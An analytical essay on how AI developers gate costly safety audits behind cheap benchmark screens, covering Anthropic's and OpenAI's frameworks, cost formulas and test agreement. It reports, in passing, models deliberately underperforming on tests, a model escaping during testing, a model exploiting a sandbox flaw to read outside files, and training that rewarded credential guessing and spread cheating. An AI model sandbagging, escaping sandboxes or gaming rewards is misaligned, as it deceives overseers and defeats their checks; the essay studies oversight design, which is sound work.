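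A new model can pass this comparison in two ways. It can score consistently below an earlier model that the developer judged safe without special safeguards. Or it can perform about as well as an earlier model that specific safeguards had made safe, provided it gets similar safeguards. Neither way requires anyone to find out directly how much the new model would help an attacker. If the developer was wrong about the earlier model, it will probably be wrong about the new one too.

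In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts first identify the obstacles that currently stop people from causing severe harm. The developer then tests whether the model removes them. For example, if most beginners can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model enables beginners to carry out laboratory procedures. Developers often compare the results with those of human experts. If a beginner using the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. Testers often use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because an attacker might find a way around the usual ones.

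A *threat simulation assessment* covers a large part of an attack from beginning to end. For a biological weapon, this might be a human uplift study in which beginners attempt a safe substitute for the core series of steps. For a cyberattack, testers might check whether the model can find and exploit new vulnerabilities without human guidance in a test environment. The main advantage is that a simulation doesn't depend on the experts having picked the right bottlenecks.

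| Assessment | Typical time | What leads to more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Days | The model improves on earlier ones and may be near a capability threshold, or it passes a preset trigger |
| Bottleneck | A few days to a couple of weeks | The model overcomes every bottleneck that the experts can identify |
| Threat simulation | Probably months for a human trial | None; the result helps in estimating risk and judging safeguards |

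The times for the first two come from the Frontier Model Forum, which counts the second from the day testers receive the model and allows extra time if they find something worrying. The Forum gives no figure for simulations. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which was of this kind, took eight weeks of sessions, and planning and analysis would have added to that.

### What moves a model to the next assessment

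After the benchmark comparison, the decision depends mainly on how close the model may be to a capability threshold and how well benchmark scores predict what it can do in the real world. Suppose a developer believes that a score of about 80% on a biology benchmark, give or take 15 points, indicates a dangerous level of ability. A model that scores 68% is within that margin, so a small improvement might matter, while one that scores 40% is far below it even if it has improved a lot.

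Nobody has a reliable way of arriving at the 80%. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers can't yet reliably predict how a given improvement on a benchmark will affect real-world capabilities. That may be why many developers also set triggers in advance, such as a certain rise in scores or a certain length of time, that lead to a fuller assessment however far the model seems from the threshold. Developers may also lean towards testing too many models, accepting lower specificity in return for higher sensitivity, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

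Experts can also overrule the scores. If a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or working with laboratory images, they may consider it worth a thorough assessment even if its general benchmark scores are below those of frontier models.

To move on from the bottleneck assessment, a model may need to overcome every bottleneck experts can identify, because a would-be attacker stuck at one necessary step can't finish. This reasoning is sound if the step really is necessary, but a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats, for instance, might still help somebody produce a known one.

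A developer who followed the sequence strictly would run a simulation only on models that both earlier tests had flagged. If the benchmark comparison flagged 80% of dangerous models, and the bottleneck tests flagged 80% of those, only 64% of dangerous models would reach a simulation. The bottleneck results can also help developers target a later simulation or a new safeguard.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this sequence a "conceptual framework" and says that real assessments often need more flexibility, with different kinds of tests run in parallel or repeatedly. A developer might run a human trial early to check whether the experts have identified the right bottlenecks. Simulation results can also help set the pass mark for cheaper tests. When a developer works this way, the benchmark comparison may only inform its judgement. The Forum's report mostly describes what developers "may" do,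 so it is better evidence of what the Forum's members consider reasonable than of how often they skip a costly test.

### Models that never enter the sequence

Developers may exempt a model from even the first assessment if its training used less than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This exemption doesn't cover models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Some laws use compute thresholds too. Developers typically skip models well below the frontier, and the Frontier Model Forum considers the expectation that such models will do poorly on general reasoning benchmarks and practical tasks enough evidence of lower risk on its own.

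Gating, or using a first check to decide which models get a fuller audit, can happen before a model exists. Research and assessment teams look at planned training runs and consider, among other things, how much computing each will use, whether it includes an important new algorithm, and whether the company intends the result as a major product. Similarly, a metallography laboratory might decide not to cut a specimen because the order form described an ordinary grade of steel.

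Some developers also watch for surprises while a model is training. They may track its benchmark scores or its *perplexity* on scientific writing, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. A sudden improvement in a risky area can lead to an immediate investigation. In some cases an unexpectedly poor result can too, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Similarly, a metallographer who found no inclusions in a cheap steel might check the specimen before concluding that the steel was clean.

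### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The clearest published gate was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May of that year. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. It counted as notably more capable if either of these was true:

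- On automated tests in risky subjects, it showed an increase of at least four times in "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it. Suppose scores on the relevant tests rise by 5 points each time a developer doubles the computation and changes nothing else. Quadrupling the computation would then raise scores by 10 points. A new model that scores 10 points above the old one therefore has four times the old model's effective compute, even if the developer used the same amount of computation and got the whole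 improvement from better algorithms. If the developer used three times the computation, and better methods made each unit 1.5 times as effective, effective compute would increase 4.5-fold.

Anthropic called the measure behind the number four an open research question and said it might replace the measure. It planned to use a weighted mixture of data on subjects such as coding and science to track the measure during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It had no similar way to add up the improvements that come after pretraining, so it used elapsed time for those. Preliminary assessments could cover existing models as well as new ones. This makes sense because an old model can become more useful to an attacker as people find better prompts and build better tools for it.

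Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, and this choice of baseline mattered. If three releases in a row each had 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, they would have 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times the compute of the last fully assessed model, and the third would trigger a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, releases growing at this rate would not have triggered an assessment until the six months were up.

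In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most important ways someone could misuse the model, test for the skills that misuse would require, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get dangerous help from a version without safety training. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round. The assessment would ideally take about a month. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen the safeguards.

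The forecast made it reasonable to skip some models. A full assessment was supposed to show that a model was far enough below the threshold to leave room for the next few improvements. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set this margin at a sixfold buffer in scale, which would more than cover a fourfold step. But Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one subject were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure in October 2024. After that, Anthropic still had a definite rule for when to test again, but only informal estimates to show that waiting that long was safe.

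Even with better forecasts, the rule could also have missed a large improvement in one subject because it relied on an average over several. A model with three times the effective compute overall might have become far better at virology and hardly better at anything else. It would then have received a full assessment only at the officer's discretion.

Even so, more frequent testing might have been less thorough. Before October 2024, the interval between tests was three months instead of six. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, although Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It concluded that the short interval had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough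 ones. Besides saving money, a gate that skips some models may therefore let a team with limited expert hours examine the others properly.

### Regular reports in place of the rule

By early 2026, the comprehensive assessments had become less conclusive. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

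Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date and gives evidence about what each can do and how it behaves, although Anthropic may analyse similar models together. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

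For publicly released models, the gate now mostly affects when Anthropic publishes a risk analysis. A model that it doesn't judge significantly more capable gets no separate analysis, but the next regular report has to include it if it is still available. The wait can be long. Suppose the chosen date for one report is 1 January and Anthropic publishes it on 31 January. A model released on 2 January isn't covered. If the next report comes out six months after the first, at the end of July, the model will have been on the market for nearly seven months. (Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document describing a model and its test results, with new releases.)

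The policy has dropped the fourfold figure and not replaced it with another number, which makes it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic should have published a separate analysis and didn't. But a person making a judgement can take account of a big jump in virology that an average would have hidden. The baseline has also changed, because a system card can count as a public analysis. If every release has a card that covers the relevant risks, the baseline may rise each time, and a series of small steps may never trigger a separate analysis. The regular reports are then the main protection against gradual change.

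Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to cover models used solely within the company only if they could pose risks from automated research or from acting against their developers' intentions, and if those risks significantly exceed the ones in an earlier report. Once Anthropic concludes that an internal model meets both conditions, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, unless it has already published one of comparable risks.

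Anthropic must arrange a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Anthropic says it is working towards seeking such reviews regularly, but the minimum requirement depends partly on how much the company redacts, which is unrelated to the model's test results.

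### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides tests into two kinds. *Scalable evaluations* are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. *Deep dives* gather further evidence, for example through expert red teaming, laboratory studies or independent evaluations. Advances in reasoning had allowed OpenAI to improve its models with less training, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

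The framework applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. Every model within its scope goes through the scalable evaluations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then reads the results and can take one of three routes:

1. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
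2. It can decide that the model hasn't crossed one and, if the scores were below the indicative thresholds, recommend no further action.
3. It can ask for a deep dive because it needs more evidence.

So the scalable evaluations can work as a gate, but the group makes the decision. It can stop after a low score, or order a deep dive if it distrusts the result. OpenAI also planned periodic deep dives to check the automated tests themselves. A similar gate applies to independent testing of capabilities. OpenAI undertakes to involve outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

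A high score doesn't necessarily lead to a deep dive either. If the group is already convinced, it can go straight to safeguards, much as a laboratory that sees a large crack under the light microscope can reject the part without using the SEM. Experts then spend their time on models with intermediate scores, whose results are hard to interpret. Unlike the laboratory, OpenAI can still release the model after adding safeguards.

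This changes the consequences of a false alarm. In the imaginary table of 100 items, each false alarm led to an unnecessary audit. Here it may instead lead to unnecessary safeguards, which can inconvenience legitimate users for as long as the model is available. If nobody examines the flagged models more closely, the developer doesn't learn how many of the flags were wrong. A developer who audits neither the flagged models nor the ones that pass can't measure the screen's sensitivity or specificity.

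OpenAI has used safeguards in this way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

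The newer document is also more explicit about how to read an automated test. According to OpenAI, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. This is reasonable if the test is easier than the real task. A model that can't solve a practice hacking exercise probably can't break into a well-defended network, but solving the exercise doesn't show that it can. However, this reasoning only works if the testers got the most out of the model. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, and a lower bound can't rule anything out on its own. The company says it also allows a safety margin. Whether a low score justifies skipping a deep dive depends largely on whether that margin is bigger than what the testers failed to elicit.

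There is hardly a first tier of testing for large-scale manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI thinks many of the dangers are better handled by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. Even if a model passed the other tests, the company would learn little about these dangers.

### What happened with o3 and Astra

The first models released under this version of the framework were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed their results and found that neither model reached "High", the lower of the framework's two thresholds, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

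In the summer of 2026, an early assessment indicated that OpenAI's Astra might have reached the higher threshold, "Critical", for cyberattacks. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached it. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to which OpenAI gave this rating. This case shows that the process can work when the early warning is strong, but not how often early assessments miss models that have reached the threshold.

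The break-in at Hugging Face is more worrying in this respect. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. The decision concerned monitoring rather than a pre-release audit, but it too depended on an estimate of the model's ability.

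The break-in happened during testing, before release. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in 2025 that some models could be dangerous before release, particularly those able to act on their own or deceive their testers. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses a version of the model to assess during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A forecast that underestimates the risk can therefore delay the tests that might have corrected it.

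OpenAI responded partly by monitoring more models. According to Constantin, the new system samples every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. This requirement covers more models than before but still depends on an estimate of capability, so a model whose ability OpenAI underestimates could again fall below the threshold.

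OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks of going ahead, but OpenAI describes that as a goal to build towards because it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was requiring one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under rules like these, a developer can use a low benchmark score as part of its argument that a frontier model is safe, but the model must still be reviewed.

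## When is it worth testing cheaply first?

Anthropic's old fourfold rule and OpenAI's framework both let a developer skip expensive tests after an unremarkable result on cheap ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the skipped audits would have cost, and on how much harm is done by the dangerous models those audits would have caught.

### The condition for gating

Suppose a deep audit costs C, a screen costs c, and the screen flags a share f of all models. Auditing every model costs C per model. Screening every model and auditing only the flagged ones costs an average of c + fC per model, which saves C(1 − f) − c.

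In return, the developer accepts some extra misses. Let m be the share of all models that are dangerous, that the screen passes, and that an audit would have caught. Dangerous models that the audit would have missed anyway don't count, because they slip through under either policy. If each extra miss costs L, gating pays when

C(1 − f) > c + mL.

L is the harm a missed model might do, multiplied by the chance that it does it. It includes only harm that the audit would have prevented, so if the result can't change what the developer does next, L is zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a version of this argument to explain why the company may leave out human uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. The results probably wouldn't change its assessment. The argument can also apply to a very capable model. Anthropic couldn't say with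 full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but treated it as though it had, so one more test showing that it had would have changed little.

Factories have long used a similar rule, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming described in his book *Out of the Crisis*. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a later repair, and should otherwise inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 on testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair in a finished set. Testing would have broken even if one circuit in 100 were bad. Only 1.5 in 10,000 were, so the company was wasting about 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60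 circuits.

The screen sorts the models into two groups, and gating applies Deming's rule to each group. Because one group contains a much higher share of dangerous models, it can be worth auditing every model in that group and none in the other.

### A case with 100 models

In a hypothetical pool of 100 models, 5 are dangerous. The screen has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the audit has a sensitivity of 0.9. A screen costs 1 unit and an audit costs 100.

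On average, the screen flags 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Screening all 100 models costs 100, and auditing the 23.5 flagged ones costs 2,350. The total is 2,450, compared with 10,000 for auditing every model.

Auditing everything catches 4.5 dangerous models on average (5 × 0.9). If the two tests err independently, gating catches 4.05 (5 × 0.9 × 0.9), because a dangerous model is caught only if both tests flag it. Gating misses 0.45 more dangerous models on average but saves 7,550 units. It is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than 7,550 / 0.45, or about 16,800 units, the price of 168 audits.

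That figure compares gating with auditing everything, but a developer could also test nothing. The next table adds the cost of the tests to the expected cost of all misses, including those an audit would not have prevented.

| Policy | A miss costs 5 audits | A miss costs 50 audits | A miss costs 500 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test nothing | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Gate | 2,925 | 7,200 | 49,950 |
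| Audit everything | 10,250 | 12,500 | 35,000 |

Gating is the cheapest of the three if a miss costs between about 6 and 168 times as much as an audit. At $400,000 per audit, the amount METR's Hugging Face inquiry used in API credits, the upper limit is about $67 million. A missed model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer should audit everything. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $10 million and gating is better. These chances are hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten, so two people who agree on everything else in the formula can still reach opposite conclusions.

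The result also depends heavily on how many dangerous models the screen catches. If it caught only half of them, gating would add 2.25 misses and the limit would fall from 168 audits to about 34. If instead the audit caught only half of the dangerous models and the screen stayed as it was, gating would add just 0.25 misses and the limit would rise to about 302 audits.

### Shared and separate blind spots

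The figure of 0.45 depends on the assumption that dangerous models that get past the screen are no harder for the audit to catch than other dangerous models, which may be false. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which is about tests for a disease of sheep, gives the formula for two tests in series. If the screen has sensitivity s and the audit has sensitivity a, both flag a dangerous item with probability sa + k. Here k is the covariance, which is zero if the tests err independently, positive if they tend to miss the same items, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. With a prevalence of p, the share of extra misses is therefore

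m = p(a(1 − s) − k).

In the case of the 100 models, k can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.09.

| The two tests miss | Share of the screen's misses that the audit would catch | Extra misses from gating | Gating pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same models | 0% | 0 | no limit |
| models independently | 90% | 0.45 | 168 audits |
| different models | 100% | 0.5 | 151 audits |

In the first row, gating adds no misses, though the developer still misses an average of 0.5 dangerous models, as it would by auditing everything. This is possible only because the screen is as sensitive as the audit. If the screen caught half of the dangerous models and the audit caught 90%, gating would add at least 2 misses, even if the screen also missed every dangerous model the audit missed.

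*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of repeated tests missing the same case. Patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer. The first test found nine, and the second found eight of those nine but also missed the tenth. If the errors had been independent, the two tests together should have caught 99% of cancers on average, but they caught only 90%. Making the second test conditional on the first would have missed no additional cancers here, though ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

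Repeating a test can easily miss the same problems twice. Developers usually pay for an audit because it works differently from the screen, but this is also when using the screen to choose which models to audit loses the most, because models with problems only the audit can detect may never be audited. Similarly, a laboratory that sent duplex steel to an electron microscope only if it looked wrong under a light microscope could have passed every piece embrittled at 475 °C, since the changes are mostly too fine to see with light.

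Different AI tests also seem to miss different problems. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal tests did not. In one of them, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to read files outside it. This happened in one of thousands of trials, and Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. If Anthropic had used its internal tests to decide whether external evaluators got to see the model, it might not have found out about the incident before release.

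### Where to look among 200 behaviours

The condition is easier to meet with targeting, because every model is still audited whatever the screen finds. Suppose auditors want to check one model for 200 possible bad behaviours, such as guessing passwords or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The model has 10 of them. The auditors have time for 20 checks, each of which is always correct.

Suppose 10 of 200 behaviours are faulty, and auditors check 20. If they choose the 20 at random, they find 1 fault on average (20 × 10/200), and about a third of the time they find none. Now suppose a cheap screen ranks the behaviours from most to least suspicious, and 5 of the 10 faults are in its top 20. The auditors find 5 faults by checking those 20. They would need 100 random checks to find that many on average, so screening saves 80 checks. If a check costs 100 and screening costs 1 per behaviour,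 the auditors spend 200 on screening to save 8,000.

Even a useless ranking would cost them only the 200, since they would then find about as many faults as by random choice. (A ranking that tended to put real faults near the bottom would be worse than random choice.)

However, the auditors can't learn much about the other 180 behaviours from the ranked checks. A quarter of the top 20 were faulty, but the auditors chose those 20 because they looked suspicious, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all 200 are faulty. The other 180 might contain no faults or dozens. A random sample of 20 would give an unbiased but rough estimate of the total.

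Much of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for deception and similar behaviour, has a comparable structure. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts. Its experts chose hundreds of them to read, using various selection methods, and AI models helped with the review. This took many person-days of expert time, but reading every transcript by hand would have taken far more. However, a ranking can include only transcripts that someone has generated, and Anthropic says one of its main automated tests has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents.

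### A few leading models

Many of the largest developers have only a handful of important models a year to consider for an audit, most of them near the frontier. If a developer releases four such models and the screen flags three, gating saves the cost of one audit minus the cost of four screens. At the prices above, that is 96 of the 400 units it would cost to audit all four. If the screen flags all four, gating only adds the cost of the screens.

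In biology, the screens now flag the leading models. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of practical virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. According to a post published by METR (2026), AI models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a benchmark alone can now do little to rule out danger.

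Skipping an audit may also save less than its average price suggests. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. But METR's post describes most of the cost as fixed, and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. If, purely for illustration, $1.6 million of that were fixed and each of three models added $100,000, the average would be about $630,000 per model, but leaving one out would save only $100,000. The second figure is the one that belongs in the formula as C. (If the researchers wanted to measure each model's effect separately, they would need more participants, and C would be higher.)

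Sharing a trial between models is difficult when they come out at different times. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR's post therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks for each model in between, so that a new model would not need its own trial before release.

The proposal is only for releases that the developer can reverse to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards, so a miss does harm for a few months at most. It can't do that for copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded. L is then much larger for the same miss, so a gate that was reasonable for a model on the company's servers may not be reasonable for a downloadable one.

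### Thousands of variants

The variants that people make from existing models are at the other extreme. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report, about 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Auditing 200 a day at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a day, so without a cheap test, these models would usually go untested.

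Even the cheap test may be too expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one AI agent through eight benchmarks. At that price, testing the new Qwen derivatives alone would cost $160,000 a day. Many derivatives are little more than compressed copies, so it might be sensible to first check what has changed.

Companies that let customers fine-tune models on their systems can screen every fine-tuned model. OpenAI checks every one, according to its developer page *Safety checks*. Microsoft first scans the customer's training data, then automatically tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

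Variants of one model also share many of its strengths and faults. A single audit of the original can therefore provide some evidence about all of them, but a screen that misses a fault in one variant may well miss it in a thousand others. Developers face a similar problem with the snapshots they save during training. Anthropic tests several of these as well as the final model. In its human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considered this snapshot representative, and the results apply to the released model only if it was.

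A limit on expert time has much the same effect as a large number of models. According to METR's post, the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, not money. Suppose the experts can audit only 20 of the 100 models in the earlier case. They catch 0.9 dangerous models on average if they choose at random, and about 3.4 if they choose from the flagged ones. Since they can't audit every model, the extra misses that count against gating in the formula are no longer a reason to reject it.

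### The case for screening everything

A developer who plans to audit every model can still benefit from screening them all. In the case of the 100 models, this adds 1% to the bill, and the results can show the auditors where to start. The same test also gives comparable results for each new model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that automated tests are the best cheap and repeatable evidence available, and that people who dismiss them are asking for a quality of evidence that budgets and release schedules can't sustain. (SecureBio helps to build such tests.)

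Screening tests aren't always cheap. One pass of a software-engineering benchmark can cost more than $2,200 with a frontier model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a developer may need dozens of passes. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into a form that computers can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 each. Failed attempts accounted for nearly 62% of the total. Difficult tests tend to be best at distinguishing strong models, but they can also take the longest to run.

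Building the test also costs money. SecureBio puts the cost at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR's post puts one well-known biology benchmark within that range, at an estimated $0.4 million, but another at $2.9 million, more than the laboratory trial cost. If developers used the more expensive benchmark on 100 models before it became too easy, building it would cost $29,000 per model, but with only ten models the figure would be $290,000, approaching the price of an audit.

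Sometimes it is cheaper to skip the screen and go straight to the experts. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of how a company can test whether a model's share of bad responses is above some limit. For each response, the method chooses a cheap AI judge, an expensive human, or the AI first and then perhaps the human. In simulations, it relied almost entirely on humans when they were inexpensive and on the AI when humans were very expensive. It saved the most between those extremes, up to 36% in one set of simulations and 39% in another, compared with the cheaper of using only humans or only the AI. Gating saved about 75% in the 100-model case, but it did so partly by accepting more misses, whereas this method held error rates to fixed limits.

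### The case for auditing everything

The main argument for auditing every model is that L may be enormous. SecureBio makes this point about biology, where wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends a very sensitive first test, followed by a more expensive second test for those who test positive. Such a gate can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch anything the audit would miss.

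Deming's rule assumes a stable process, which is another reason for caution. A factory that stops inspecting all of its incoming parts still has to check enough of them to know that the supplier's quality hasn't changed. Papadakis, who worked on inspection in manufacturing, adds that the incoming parts must not include batches made while the process was out of control. In several of the factories he studied, managers hoped to improve the process enough to stop inspecting everything, but never did.

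AI training is much less stable than a good production line. While Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1, some practice environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to environments it had not trained on. An estimate of prevalence based on earlier models would not have accounted for that mistake. Deming's rule gives no reason to trust a new supplier's first batch, and each new training method is a bit like a new supplier.

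But an audit can miss things too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although this might have helped them solve problems. In its post, METR raises the possibility that such trials underestimate what models can do in real use. A developer loses less by skipping a weaker audit.

Limited expert time matters here too. In the 100-model example, gating leaves 23.5 models to audit on average, so a team that audited all 100 in the same total time would have less than a quarter as much time for each. If the tests err independently, gating catches 81% of the dangerous models, so auditing everything is safer only if the shorter audits catch more than that.

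## How well do cheap tests predict what costly tests find?

In the 100-model example, the screen was assumed to catch 90% of dangerous models. To measure the real figure, a developer would have to screen many models and then audit all of them, including the ones that looked harmless. Apparently nobody has done this. Existing comparisons are narrower. One covers dozens of behaviours in two small models, and the others compare cheap test results for a few large models with an expert's grade, a laboratory trial or a simulated attack.

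### One pass instead of thirty

The most direct test comes from an audit of character traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026). It covered 53 traits, such as empathy, sarcasm and sycophancy, in two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, the audit examined whether the model shows it by default and, if not, whether altering the model's internal activity could bring it out.

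The researchers had the model answer questions while playing a character with the trait, and then one without it. They averaged the model's internal activations over each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, a *persona vector*, is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds roughly to the trait. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers new questions is called steering, and it usually makes the trait stronger. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

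The full examination is a sweep of 30 settings: five layers of the model, each at six steering strengths including zero. It takes roughly 13 hours per trait on a powerful processor. Zeng and colleagues then label the trait using two numbers, the baseline score without steering and the average gain at the highest strength:

- *Natural*: the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- *Steerable*: the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10.
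- *Intractable*: the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the method yields no usable vector, for example because the model refuses to play the character.

The screen uses only the baseline score, which comes from 20 to 40 questions asked without steering. If the score is 70 or more, the screen labels the trait natural and skips the sweep. It also skips the sweep for traits that the model refuses to act out. All other traits get the full sweep.

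The screen agreed with the sweep on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Most of the disagreements only wasted computing time, because the screen flagged a trait for a sweep that then found it to be natural. Skipping a steerable trait is a more serious error. The screen skipped none of the 28 steerable traits in Qwen and one of the 18 in gpt-oss, which was optimism. Overall, it skipped the sweep for 40% of traits in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss.

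These are good results, but part of the agreement comes from the study's design. The screen's cut-off of 70 is also part of the definition of the labels it predicts, and Zeng and colleagues tested it on the same traits and models, with none held back. A trait counts as a serious error only if it starts at 70 or above and still gains more than 10 points on average. Such a trait has at most 30 points left to gain, so few were likely to qualify.

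When Zeng and colleagues moved the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75, no labels changed, but moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model. The labels are therefore more sensitive to the gain, which the screen doesn't measure.

Some of the labelling is also hard to explain. Optimism had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions. And a trait that went from the screen to a sweep should have had a baseline below 70, so it shouldn't have qualified as natural in the sweep. Perhaps the baseline differed between the two measurements.

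Both tests also used the same judge, gpt-oss-20b, which was one of the two models being examined. If it consistently misjudged a trait, the screen and the sweep would both be wrong, and their shared error would look like agreement.

Even the full sweep could miss something important, and a screen that agreed with it perfectly would miss the same thing. The usual method produced no vector for the trait "evil" in gpt-oss because the model refused to supply examples, which is why the results for gpt-oss cover only 52 traits. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a version of gpt-oss that somebody had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. The score for evil rose to about 62 out of 100 at the most effective setting.

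### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also has models do some of its staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. Comparing the scores with those grades gives a small test of how well an index based on automated benchmarks predicts practical ability.

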